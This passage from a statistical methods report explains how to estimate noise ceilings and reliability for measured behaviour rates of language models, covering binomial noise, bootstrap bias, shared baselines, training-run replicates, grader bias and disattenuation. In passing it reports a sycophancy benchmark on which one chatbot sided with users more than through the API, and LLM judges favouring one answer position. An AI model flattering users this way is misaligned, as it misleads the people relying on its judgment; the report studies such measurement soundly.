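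Adding extreme units, by contrast, raises reliability. Suppose a researcher adds prompts to the running example on which the model always shows the behaviour, until they make up a tenth of the set. With ten responses per prompt, R rises from 0.56 to 0.92 and the ceiling from 0.75 to 0.96, although the original prompts' rates are as noisy as before. A predictor that only separates the added prompts from the rest, giving all the original prompts the same score, would correlate with the measured rates at 0.90, which is 94% of the ceiling, even though it cannot rank the original prompts.

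A ceiling therefore applies only to the units used to estimate it, or to new units from the same population. If some units are obvious extremes, recalculating both R and the predictor's score without them shows how much of the result they account for.

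## Computing the ceiling from counts when there is only one run

Researchers can calculate R from a single run if they saved, for each prompt, the number of responses and the number that showed the behaviour. They don't need to rerun the prompts or split the responses, because for yes-or-no outcomes the size of the noise follows from the behaviour's rate and the number of responses.

### Subtracting the binomial noise

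A rate measured from n independent responses has a variance of p(1 − p)/n around the true rate p, called *binomial noise*. Because p is unknown, the estimate uses the measured rate p̂ instead, which makes it slightly too small on average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias.

1. For each unit, calculate p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).
2. Average the results over all units. This is the noise variance.
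3. Calculate the variance of the measured rates across units and subtract the noise variance.
4. Divide what is left by the variance of the measured rates. This gives R, and its square root is the ceiling.

For the six prompts measured twice at the start of this report, the first set of counts gives a noise variance of 0.0099 and a total variance of 0.0260. R is therefore 0.0161/0.0260, or 0.62, and the ceiling is 0.79. The ceiling is 0.85 when computed from the second set of counts and 0.80 when computed from the true rates. When every unit has the same number of responses, this calculation gives the same R as the intraclass correlation formula in the previous section.

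Neuroscientists use the same subtraction for brain recordings. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) analysed the method and compared it with split halves in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*. Both methods recover the true ceiling when all repetitions of a stimulus are alike and there are enough stimuli, and they gave nearly the same estimates on two real sets of recordings. Both overestimate the ceiling when it is low and there are few stimuli, because researchers set negative estimates to zero but keep those that are too high by chance.

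Behaviour rates have the same problem. If 100 prompts all had a true rate of 0.10, there would be no differences between them to predict. With ten responses per prompt, R would still be positive in nearly half of studies, and the ceilings in those studies would average around 0.3.

The formula is correct only if each response has its own fresh context. With 50 responses in a single context, the running example has a ceiling of 0.57, but the counts give 0.98. With five responses in each of ten contexts, the correct ceiling is 0.87, but the counts give 0.94. In both cases the formula accounts for sampling randomness but misses some or all of the chance variation from which contexts the prompt received. A study with several responses per context should calculate the noise from the context averages instead.

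### How many responses a study needs

A beta distribution with parameters a and b has mean a/(a + b). If true rates follow it, the average binomial variance of one response is exactly a + b times the variance between units. With n responses the noise is n times smaller, so

R = n / (n + a + b).

The sum a + b is therefore the number of responses at which signal and noise are equal. It equals m(1 − m)/V − 1, where m is the mean rate and V is the variance of the true rates. In the running example, this is 0.09/0.01 − 1 = 8, and because the mean is 0.10, the distribution is Beta(0.8, 7.2).

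| Responses per prompt | Reliability R | Ceiling √R |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

To reach a ceiling of C, a study needs

n = (a + b) · C² / (1 − C²)

responses per unit. A ceiling of 0.95 takes about 75 in the running example. On the benchmarks that Wang measured, a + b is about 1, so ten answers per question would be enough.

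Replacing a + b with m(1 − m)/V − 1 makes the formula for R valid for any distribution of true rates, so it works even when the beta distribution fits them poorly. The distribution's shape does matter for rank correlations and simulations.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of how many responses each prompt needs. With 100 prompts and ten responses each, the 95% interval for R is about 0.35 to 0.70 (see the previous section), so reaching a ceiling of 0.95 could take anywhere from 40 to 170 responses per prompt. A pilot with 1,000 prompts would narrow that range to about 60 to 90.

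The reliability of a single response is r = 1/(a + b + 1), or 0.11 in the example. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) estimates the same quantity from logs of how often a model solves each problem, but uses it to calculate the number of independent attempts that would be equivalent to n attempts at one problem, which is n/[1 + (n − 1)r]. By that formula, ten responses to one prompt in the example give as much information about the overall rate as one response to each of five different prompts.

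### Simulating the second run

A *parametric bootstrap* simulates the missing second run. It is useful for rank correlations, which have no simple formula when many units tie.

1. Give each unit a rate.
2. Simulate n yes-or-no responses per unit from that rate, then do it again for a second simulated run.
3. Correlate the two simulated runs across units.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times and average the correlations to get R.

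*Strangers to Themselves*, for example, estimates its ceilings from 300 simulated pairs of runs. The first step, choosing a rate for each unit, is difficult because measured rates already contain noise, and simulating from them adds more.

Let V be the variance of the true rates and E the noise variance. The measured rates have a variance of V + E, and the simulation treats all of it as real differences between units. It then adds new noise of roughly E to each run, so the two simulated runs correlate at about

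(V + E) / (V + 2E) = 1 / (2 − R).

The correlation between simulated runs can never fall below one half. Suppose again that every prompt has a true rate of exactly 0.10, so that R is zero. With ten responses per prompt, chance alone gives the measured rates a variance of 0.09/10 = 0.009. The simulation counts this variance as signal and adds noise with a variance of (0.09 − 0.009)/10 = 0.0081. The simulated runs then correlate at 0.009/0.0171, or 0.53, which implies a ceiling of 0.73 even though the measured rates differ only by chance and those differences can't be predicted.

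| True R | R from simulating with measured rates, ten responses | Correct ceiling | Ceiling from the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The error is small when measurements are reliable and largest when they are unreliable, which is when a ceiling matters most. For yes-or-no outcomes, simulating from the measured rates is the same as drawing two samples with replacement from the actual responses. Kahveci and colleagues found that this method overestimates reliability.

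If all units have n responses, a reader can correct a published value without the data. When R* is the simulated Pearson correlation, the true reliability is

R = 1 − [n/(n − 1)] · (1/R* − 1).

Researchers can avoid the error by shrinking the measured rates towards their mean before simulating. Multiplying each rate's distance from the mean by √R, with R taken from the subtraction method, gives the shrunken rates the same variance as the true rates. In the running example with ten responses, a measured rate of 0 becomes 0.025 and a rate of 0.30 becomes 0.25. The simulation then returns the correct R of 0.56.

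Most statistical software shrinks by R instead of √R. This gives the best guess for each unit, but the guesses vary less than the true rates, and simulating from them would give 0.40.

For rank correlations, the simulated rates must match the whole distribution of true rates, not just its variance. One way to do this is to draw a rate from Beta(a + c, b + n − c) for each unit with c cases in n responses, and use that rate in both simulated runs. If the beta distribution fits the true rates, the drawn rates have the same distribution.

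*Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation for brain scans that separates signal from noise before generating any data. It also derives a direct formula that gives the same ceiling, so for Pearson correlation a correct simulation adds nothing to the subtraction method.

### When some units are noisier than others

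Studies often have more responses for some units than for others, because calls fail or because the data come from several sources. Cumlin developed a version of the ceiling for human ratings, where this is normal, and called it ρ-Perfect. Its formula is

ρ-Perfect = √{[Var(y) − mean(s_i²/m_i)] / Var(y)},

where y is an item's average rating, s_i² is the variance of the ratings of item i, and m_i is their number. For yes-or-no outcomes s_i²/m_i equals p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), so the subtraction method is a special case. Each unit simply uses its own n.

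Using the average number of responses instead can cause a large error. Suppose half the prompts in the running example have 5 responses and the other half have 50. The average noise variance is (0.0160 + 0.0016)/2 = 0.0088, which gives a ceiling of 0.73. Using the average of 27.5 responses would give 0.88. The half with 5 responses contributes most of the noise, and extra responses on the other half don't reduce that noise.

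Cumlin also compared ρ-Perfect with two older measures on the four datasets from the earlier test of the square-root relation, this time dividing the raters into two groups. Each measure used only the first group's ratings to estimate the actual correlation between the two groups' average ratings.

| Dataset | Ratings per item | Correlation between groups | ρ-Perfect squared | ICC | Subsampling |
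|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,974 speech clips | 8 | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.822 | 0.893 |
| 1,349 films | 5 to 583 | 0.728 | 0.719 | 0.898 | 0.879 |
| 20,100 speech clips | 17 to 146 | 0.297 | 0.269 | 0.326 | 0.716 |
| 60 songs | 6 to 100 | 0.502 | 0.483 | 0.554 | 0.807 |

The squared value of ρ-Perfect was too low in all four datasets, by at most 0.03. The ICC in this comparison assumes that every item has the same number of ratings, and its error was largest for the films, where the number varied most. Cumlin suggests that the subsampling measure, which has been used for speech ratings, overestimates reliability because the two averages it compares share some ratings.

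Cumlin then used ρ-Perfect to examine a program that predicts how good a speech recording sounds, on 2,500 clips with five ratings each. Over all clips, the program's correlation with the ratings was 0.873 and the ceiling was 0.954. On clean recordings, the correlation fell to 0.621 and the ceiling to 0.816. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.392 and the ceiling was 0.701. Noisy ratings account for part of both declines in correlation. But the correlation also fell as a share of the ceiling, from 92% overall to 76% on clean clips and 56% on distorted ones, so the program is also worse at ranking these clips.

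Cumlin recommends a minimum of 50 items with three ratings each. Behaviour rates usually need many more responses than that, as the beta formula shows.

### Behaviours that most prompts never show

A prompt with no cases in ten responses has an estimated noise of zero, as if its rate were known exactly. If its true rate is 0.02, this happens 82% of the time. Otherwise the estimate is at least five times too high. The average over many such prompts is correct, so the noise estimate works for a whole set of prompts but not for single ones.

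This rules out some otherwise sensible procedures. Weighting each prompt by the inverse of its estimated noise would give infinite weight to every prompt with an observed rate of zero. Calculating a separate reliability for each unit has the same weakness. *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* (Nieser and Harris, 2024) reports that this is common in health care because providers treat different numbers of patients. If the noise were estimated from each provider's own rate, a clinic that happened to have no complications among ten patients would appear perfectly measured.

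Rare behaviours also need far more responses. The table assumes that true rates follow a beta distribution with a standard deviation about equal to the mean, as in the running example.

| Mean rate | a + b | Prompts at zero after ten responses | Ceiling with ten responses | Responses needed for a ceiling of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8 | 50% | 0.75 | 75 |
| 0.01 | 98 | 91% | 0.30 | about 910 |
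| 0.001 | 998 | 99% | 0.10 | about 9,200 |

At the two lower rates, the required number works out at about nine expected cases on an average prompt.

The estimate of R also becomes unstable, because it depends on a few prompts. Suppose 100 prompts with ten responses each produce three cases in total. If the cases fall on three different prompts, R is slightly below zero. If all three fall on one prompt, R is 0.74 and the ceiling is 0.86. Only the second pattern is evidence that prompts differ, but it depends entirely on one prompt, which a bootstrap over prompts would omit from more than a third of its samples.

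R is undefined when there are no cases, as happened for nine combinations of model and evaluation in *Strangers to Themselves*. The prompts may still differ, because a prompt with no cases in 20 responses could have a true rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same loss of information at the other end of the scale, where the best models answer every question on a benchmark correctly and their scores no longer distinguish them.

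### Difficulty labels from a few attempts

Some studies turn each measured rate into a yes-or-no label. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied training that rewards a model for answers a program can check. They found mathematics problems that the model sometimes solved during training but hardly got better at, and called them unlearnable. They applied this label if the trained model solved a problem in fewer than 10% of 32 attempts. To reduce noise, they kept only problems that met the definition in all three training runs.

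Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, examined how far such labels can be trusted, using a small model and 1,023 problems. They mainly studied a simpler label, "difficult", for problems solved in at most 10% of attempts. With 16 attempts, a problem with a true success rate of 0.10 gets this label 51% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.20 gets it 14% of the time, so two evaluations of the same model will label different sets of problems as difficult.

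Chakma and colleagues measured agreement as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either. To predict agreement for any number of attempts, they first used 128 attempts per problem to estimate the distribution of true success rates, without assuming the distribution had a particular shape. They didn't use the raw success rates because these would have made the labels look too stable, as in the faulty bootstrap.

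| Attempts per problem | Predicted agreement | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | – |
| 16 | 0.73 | – |
| 32 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 | – |
| 2,111 | 0.95 | – |

The predictions for 40 and 64 attempts were fixed before the data were collected, and both measurements fell within the predicted intervals. The last two rows are projections beyond the range of the data. The variance between blocks of attempts at the same problem was 98.5% of the binomial value, so binomial noise described the attempts well.

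Agreement rises slowly with more attempts because problems close to the threshold keep switching labels. It can even fall slightly, from a predicted 0.74 with ten attempts to 0.72 with nineteen, because one success in nineteen is a stricter limit than one in ten. A predictor scored against these labels is penalized when they switch, so it is better to score it against the rates.

Most of the apparent difference between training runs was also sampling noise. With 32 attempts, sets from different training runs agreed at 0.75, and two evaluations of one trained model agreed at 0.80. Evaluating the same model twice therefore produced about 81% as much disagreement as comparing different training runs.

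Requiring the same label in every run doesn't remove this noise. A problem with a true success rate of exactly 0.10 has a 60% chance of getting the label in a run of 32 attempts, but only an 8% chance of getting it in all five runs. The labelled set therefore shrinks towards problems the model almost never solves. Only 54% of the problems that 128 attempts identified as difficult got the label in all five runs. Pooling the attempts works better. A single estimate from 128 attempts gave an agreement of 0.88, compared with 0.79 when the same attempts were split into four blocks and the label was required in each.

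The rule for excluding problems that the model never solved during training mattered even more. Single training runs gave between 145 and 150 unlearnable problems. Excluding every problem unsolved in at least one of the five runs left 74, while excluding only those unsolved in all five left 228. Of the 218 problems that the stricter rule removed, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts.

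The model did learn the problems that Chen and colleagues had labelled unlearnable more slowly, improving at roughly a third of the rate it showed on other hard problems. But part of the proposed explanation was a measurement effect. Chen and colleagues had found that these problems have unusual gradients, the directions in which training on a problem would change the model. Each gradient is an average over correct answers, and in Chakma and colleagues' data, unlearnable problems had a median of 8 correct answers, compared with 65 for easy ones. Averaging over fewer answers leaves more noise, which lowers the similarity between two gradients just as it lowers a correlation. Easy problems' gradients were 2.3 times as similar to each other as those of unlearnable problems, but only 1.5 times as similar when every gradient was averaged over 11 correct answers. Fewer than half of the unlearnable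 problems had enough correct answers for that comparison.

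## What goes wrong when noise is shared

The derivation of the ceiling assumes that the two measurements have independent errors and that the predictor is independent of those errors. If the measurements share noise, as they do when a retest reuses contexts, they agree too closely and the ceiling comes out too high, which makes every predictor look worse than it is. If the predictor shares noise with the measured rates, its score changes, usually upwards.

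| What is shared | Estimated ceiling | Predictor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Two measured changes subtract the same baseline estimate | Too high | Unchanged |
| The predictor uses the baseline estimate that the change subtracts | Unchanged | Pushed in the negative direction |
| Related training runs count as independent | Too high | Unchanged |
| The predictor uses the measured responses | Unchanged | Too high |
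| The same responses select the units and score them | Too high or too low | Too high or too low |
| The grader makes the same errors in every run | Too high for the true behaviour | Higher if the predictor has the same bias, otherwise usually lower |

### Two changes measured from one baseline

Many studies predict a change in a behaviour rate, such as how much more often a model flatters users after extra training. The measured change is P − B, where B is the measured rate before training and P is the measured rate after it. Researchers often measure the original model only once and subtract the same B from every later measurement. If B happens to be too low on some prompt, every measured change on that prompt is too high. The covariance between two measured changes is then

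Var(true change) + Var(error in B).

Medical trials have the same problem when several treatments share one control group. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* gives the resulting correlation between two comparisons as 1/(1 + k), where the control group has k times as many patients as each treatment group, so the correlation is 0.5 when the groups are equal in size. Two changes in a behaviour rate measured from the same baseline measurement would also correlate at 0.5 if training had changed nothing and all the measurements were equally noisy. Taking the square root would then give a ceiling of 0.71, even though there is no real change to predict.

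In the running example, ten responses per prompt give a noise variance of 0.008. Suppose training changes the true rates by amounts with a variance of 0.005 across prompts, and we again sample ten responses per prompt after training.

| Responses per prompt in the baseline | Correlation between two changes with a shared baseline | False ceiling | Correct ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
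| 100 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

A larger baseline sample shrinks the error, and giving each of the two measurements its own baseline removes it.

The rate before training is also an obvious predictor of the change, but any error that raises the measured rate lowers the measured change, which pushes their correlation in the negative direction. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* calls this *mathematical coupling*. According to *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, a random variable X correlates at about −0.71 with Y − X even when X and Y are unrelated. If training had no effect in the running example, the measured rate before training would still correlate at −0.47 with the measured change, so the prompts with the highest rates would seem to improve most. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* recounts that researchers in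 many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported this pattern and concluded that the drugs worked best in patients with very high pressure. The pattern disappeared under more suitable analyses. Researchers can avoid the problem by using one set of baseline responses for the predictor and another for the change.

### Why a training seed is a different replicate

Scores can vary far more between models trained with different seeds than between repeated samples from one model. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three models trained by the same method with different seeds scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on MATH-500, while resampling one trained model's responses typically changes its score by only about 0.006 on large benchmarks.

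A study can therefore repeat only the sampling if it is predicting how one trained model behaves, but it has to repeat the training to predict what a training method will do. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) gives an example of repeated sampling. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After further training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Splitting the trained model's attempts into halves gave 53 and 52 successes out of 64 on the first problem and zero in both halves on the second. The difference is clearly real for that trained model, but comparing the halves cannot show whether another training run would produce it.

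The effect of training seeds varies between studies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice the error from having only 1,000 test items. In Chakma and colleagues' study of difficulty labels, however, resampling one model produced most of the apparent disagreement between training runs.

Changing the training seed may also leave other sources of variation untouched. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a web agent to correct specific mistakes, varying both the seed and the sample of training data. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in success. The rest came from the data sample and from differences between runs with the same seed and data. On the hardest task, the data sample alone accounted for 48%. Runs that share their training data would therefore give too high a ceiling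 for predicting a run trained on a new sample.

### Eighteen training runs on two base models

Duan's study of gains in mathematics uses complete training runs as replicates. Eight runs start from the base model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill below) and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (Qwen-Math). Duan sampled each trained model 64 times per problem and each base model usually 256 times. The main analysis covers problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts.

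Some of the runs were related. Two R1-Distill runs were trained on the outputs of a third, JustRL, and their average gains correlated with JustRL's at 0.82. Three Qwen-Math runs came from one project. Duan called each of these groups a *family*. To analyse only independent runs, Duan kept one run per family on Qwen-Math and dropped the whole JustRL family on R1-Distill.

Treating related runs as independent is a form of *pseudoreplication*. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one journal issue and suspected it in another 36%. This error can greatly inflate the estimated ceiling. Suppose single runs correlate at 0.30. The average of four independent runs then has a ceiling of 0.79. If each of the four also has a near-copy, the average of all eight is no more reliable, but calculating the ceiling as if they were independent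 gives 0.92.

| | R1-Distill | Qwen-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 156 | 249 |
| Ceiling, all runs | 0.94 (8 runs) | 0.91 (10 runs) |
| Ceiling, independent runs | 0.89 (5 runs) | 0.90 (8 runs) |
| Ceiling, independent runs with separate baselines | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Share of one run's variance common to independent runs | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Share of one run's variance from sampling noise | 0.05 | 0.07 |

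Dropping the JustRL family lowered the ceiling from 0.94 to 0.89, but most of that fall comes from having fewer runs. Eight unrelated runs would have had a ceiling of about 0.93. Dropping the family had a clearer effect on the share of variance common to the runs, which fell from 0.45 to 0.28.

All of these runs subtract the same estimate of the base model's pass rate. When Duan gave the two halves separate baselines, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84. Part of this drop comes from extra noise, because the separate baselines used fewer samples (64 per half on Qwen-Math). For gains measured from all 256 base samples, the correct Qwen-Math ceiling is probably between 0.84 and 0.90. The runs are still highly consistent in which problems improve, including on problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions, where the ceiling with a shared baseline was 0.89 for both base models.

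The last two rows of the table show what a study with a single training run would miss. Splitting that run's responses in half would reveal only sampling noise and give a ceiling of about 0.97 for R1-Distill and 0.96 for Qwen-Math. But most of a run's gains are specific to that run, so a perfect advance predictor would reach, on average, only about 0.53 and 0.60 against one new run, the square roots of the common shares.

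### What predicted the gains

Duan tested signals that are available before training. Several measure the probability the base model assigns to a correct solution written by a larger model, so this comparison covers only the 127 and 191 problems that the larger model solved.

| Advance signal | Spearman correlation with average gain, R1-Distill | Qwen-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
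| Average likelihood of the solution's tokens | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Likelihood of the whole solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Likelihood of its least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Number of tokens outside the base model's 16 most likely | −0.51 | −0.10 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| All signals combined by regression | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| *Ceiling on the same problems* | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Combining all the signals did not improve on the larger model's pass rate, which accounted for 0.30 and 0.24 of the explainable variance (its squared correlation divided by the reliability). These shares are probably too low, because the ceilings in the table include related runs and a shared baseline. With the lower ceilings of 0.80 and 0.84, the shares would be roughly 0.42 and 0.29, so the advance signals would still leave more than half of the explainable variance unexplained.

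Duan held out each run in turn and predicted its gains from those of one *checkpoint*, or saved trained model, from another family. With a shared baseline, the checkpoint's gains were a better predictor than the best signal from the base model on 17 of the 18 runs.

| Predictor of one held-out run | R1-Distill, shared baseline | R1-Distill, separate baselines | Qwen-Math, shared baseline | Qwen-Math, separate baselines |
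|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint from another family | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Best signal from the base model | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

With a shared baseline, errors in the base model's pass rate affect the checkpoint's gains and the held-out run's gains in the same way, which makes the checkpoint look better than it is. With separate baselines, the checkpoint still came first on both models, but its lead over the best base-model signal fell from 0.16 to 0.09 on R1-Distill and from 0.17 to 0.12 on Qwen-Math. The checkpoint is effectively a rerun of the training, so its score estimates R, not √R. A noiseless advance signal could reach about √0.37 ≈ 0.61 on R1-Distill and √0.28 ≈ 0.53 on Qwen-Math, so it could beat the checkpoint by a wide margin.

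The two base models improved on largely different problems. On 152 problems that both solved at least once and in no more than half of their attempts, the models' average gains correlated at only 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.42. Noise can't explain this, because the ceilings on the same problems were 0.90 and 0.91, and correcting for attenuation raises the correlation only to about 0.31. All runs on one base model share that model's peculiarities, which are included as signal in the ceiling of about 0.9. If the two models are typical, a predictor given the problem but not the base model has a much lower limit of about √0.25, or 0.50. Duan had a language model label the R1-Distill problems by topic, number of steps and similar features, and a predictor trained on these labels captured only 0.02 of the explainable variance.

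### Predictors that use the measured responses

In the running example with ten responses per prompt, the ceiling is 0.75. Suppose a "predictor" is just the rate in five of those ten responses. Its correlation with the ten-response rate is 0.83, above the ceiling, because it shares half of the target's noise. The rate in five fresh responses would have a correlation of only 0.46.

The overlap is less obvious when the predictor reads the model's internal activations from when the model was writing the measured responses, or when the predictor trains on the test responses. Levy and colleagues avoid the overlap by leaving the run that the forecaster reads out of their rerun-consistency labels. A predictor that reads the contexts behind the measured rates also has a higher limit than one that sees only the prompt, so the two need separate ceilings.

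A finding by Sahu and Pandey weakened when they removed an overlap of this kind. They first tested their trained agents on screens from the sessions that supplied the training data, and found that the agents had learned one type of corrected click 92% of the time and another 36% of the time. On screens from new sessions, the rates were 71% and 53%, and they varied so much between training seeds that Sahu and Pandey no longer considered the difference real.

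A predictor and its target can also share errors when the same judge is used for both. In that study, one language model chose the test screens, supplied the correct actions for training and determined which actions counted as correct. Any mistake it made would appear in both the training and the score. Sahu and Pandey therefore also checked whole tasks against the website's database, without using the judge. On one site, the trained agent completed 8 of 20 tasks and the original agent completed none of 15.

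### Choosing units with the responses that score them

Researchers often keep only the prompts that show a behaviour most strongly, or compare the most extreme ones. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* uses the term *circular analysis* for selecting units and testing them with the same data. In its example, researchers group neurons by how strongly they fired before a treatment. Even if the treatment does nothing, firing seems to increase in the low group and decrease in the high group, because chance errors helped determine which group each neuron was in.

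The effect on a ceiling depends on the selection rule. The table uses the running example with ten responses per prompt and assumes normally distributed rates and errors.

| Prompts kept, by measured rate | Ceiling estimated from the same responses | Perfect predictor's score on the same responses | Perfect predictor's score on fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Top half | None, because the halves correlate at −0.10 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
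| Top and bottom quarters | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

A prompt with a low true rate gets into the top half only if its errors are high. Among the selected prompts, true rates and errors therefore become negatively correlated, and so do the two halves of the responses. Keeping only the prompts at both extremes has the opposite effect and exaggerates both the ceiling and the score. Using separate responses to select and to measure, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids both problems. The ceiling is then correct for the selected prompts, but it still differs from the ceiling for the whole collection.

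Selection also produces false gains. *Projected Distillation* trains models on problems that they failed in all 16 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a problem fails all 16 attempts 19% of the time. If it tries such a problem another 16 times, it has an 81% chance of at least one success, even without training. The study measures improvement on separate problems, so this effect does not inflate its results. In the Qwen-Math analysis with separate baselines, Duan likewise used 128 base samples to select problems and other samples to measure gains.

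### Errors that repeat in every run

Suppose a grader mistakes politeness for flattery. It will overstate the rate on prompts that attract polite answers, and it will do so again in every rerun. The measured rate is then the true rate plus a bias plus noise. If the bias is unrelated to the true rates, the reliability is

R = (V_unit + V_bias) / (V_unit + V_bias + V_noise).

Here V_bias is the variance of the bias across units, which is zero if the grader overstates every rate by the same amount. In the running example with ten responses per prompt, a V_bias of 0.005 raises R from 0.56 to 0.65 and the ceiling from 0.75 to 0.81. But the score of a predictor that matches the true rates exactly falls from 0.75 to 0.66. A predictor that also reflects the grader's bias can reach 0.81. With unlimited responses, the ceiling would rise to 1, but the predictor of the true rates would score only 0.82.

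*Validity*, unlike reliability, concerns whether a measurement captures the right thing. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges that choose the better of two responses. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, at 0.992. But when it judged each pair in both orders, it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often. On a benchmark with objectively correct answers, its chance-corrected agreement with the labels was only 0.289.

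*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) separated the effects of random and repeated errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short answers against ten-item lists of required points. Zhu knew the correct verdicts because the answers were built to contain or omit each point. The reliability coefficient, which measures how consistently the ten items rank the answers, was 0.523 for the correct verdicts and 0.522 for the judge's, although the judge got 4.7% of verdicts wrong. Random errors at that rate would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.470, but the judge's errors clustered within answers and questions, which offset the loss.

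More ratings from the same judge do not remove its bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that most of the 12 judges it tested on essay scoring were already consistent with one rating per essay, but that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Detecting the bias requires correct labels for at least some responses. Varying the judge or its instructions also helps, because errors specific to one judge then count as noise. It cannot reveal errors that all the judges share.

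The measured outcome can also include a real, repeatable effect that a study did not intend to measure. The Qwen-Math base model often failed to finish with an answer in the required format, and training corrected this. Duan therefore left out problems on which more than a quarter of the base model's responses had no final answer. With those problems included, the share of variance common to all independent runs rises from 0.36 to 0.87, and the ceiling rises from 0.90 to 0.94. Much of the extra agreement probably comes from formatting, which is weak evidence of which mathematics the model has learned.

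### The same models through an API and a chatbot

A repeatable measurement can still describe the wrong system. Researchers usually test models through an API, the connection that software developers use, while most people use a chatbot website or app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both routes. They ran every prompt five times through each route, with memory and other personal settings turned off.

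Two API runs gave the same right-or-wrong result on an item 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% for two chatbot runs. But accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and some differences were much larger. On a sycophancy test, which checks whether a model sides with the user in both versions of a dispute, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API. Rerunning the API test would not have revealed this difference.

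These agreement rates are not test-retest correlations and cannot be converted into a ceiling. If a system answered every item correctly with probability 0.98, two runs would agree 96% of the time, but R would be zero because the items would all be equally difficult.

Wang and colleagues also ranked the seven systems on each benchmark. The average Spearman correlation between the API and chatbot rankings was 0.52. It was 0.96 on a knowledge test with widely spread scores, but 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%. With only seven systems and such small gaps, noise could account for much of the disagreement on MMLU. Comparing rankings from separate API runs would show how much the rankings vary from noise alone.

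The cause of the accuracy gap is unclear. Adding publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' system prompts made the API responses about as inconsistent as the chatbots', but the average absolute accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Companies do not reveal exactly which model answers in the chatbot, so some of the gap may come from comparing different models. Whatever the cause, a ceiling estimated from API reruns applies only to predictions of API behaviour, and testing predictions about the chatbot requires rates measured on the chatbot.

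## Why dividing by an estimated ceiling can fail

Dividing a noiseless predictor's correlation with the measured rates by √R gives its correlation with the true rates. This correction, called *disattenuation*, is useful because a raw correlation mixes the quality of the predictions with the noise in the data, as *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* points out. It also makes scores comparable across test sets with different amounts of noise. But a study has only an estimate of R, written R̂ below, and when R̂ is small, a modest error in it greatly changes the corrected correlation.

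### One score and three estimates of R

Suppose a predictor has a correlation of 0.30 with the measured rates.

| Estimated R | Estimated ceiling | 0.30 divided by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 2.12 |

The predictor looks mediocre in the top row and almost perfect in the middle one, and the result in the bottom row is impossible. Repeating the same study can produce estimates about this far apart. If R is really 0.20 and the rates and errors are normally distributed, 95% of studies with 100 prompts and ten responses each will estimate R at between −0.09 and 0.39. About 8% will estimate it at zero or less, which gives no usable ceiling to divide by.

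Underestimating R also distorts the result more than overestimating it by the same amount. The correct value here is 0.30/√0.20, or 0.67. Overestimating R by 0.15 lowers the result to 0.51, while underestimating it by 0.15 raises the result to 1.34.

Psychologists have the same problem when both of their measures are noisy. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated pairs of tests that measure how well people ignore distracting information. The simulations used realistic noise and a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected correlations ran from 0.38 to 1.72, and 10.1% of them were above 1.

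### Impossible correlations between difficulty scores

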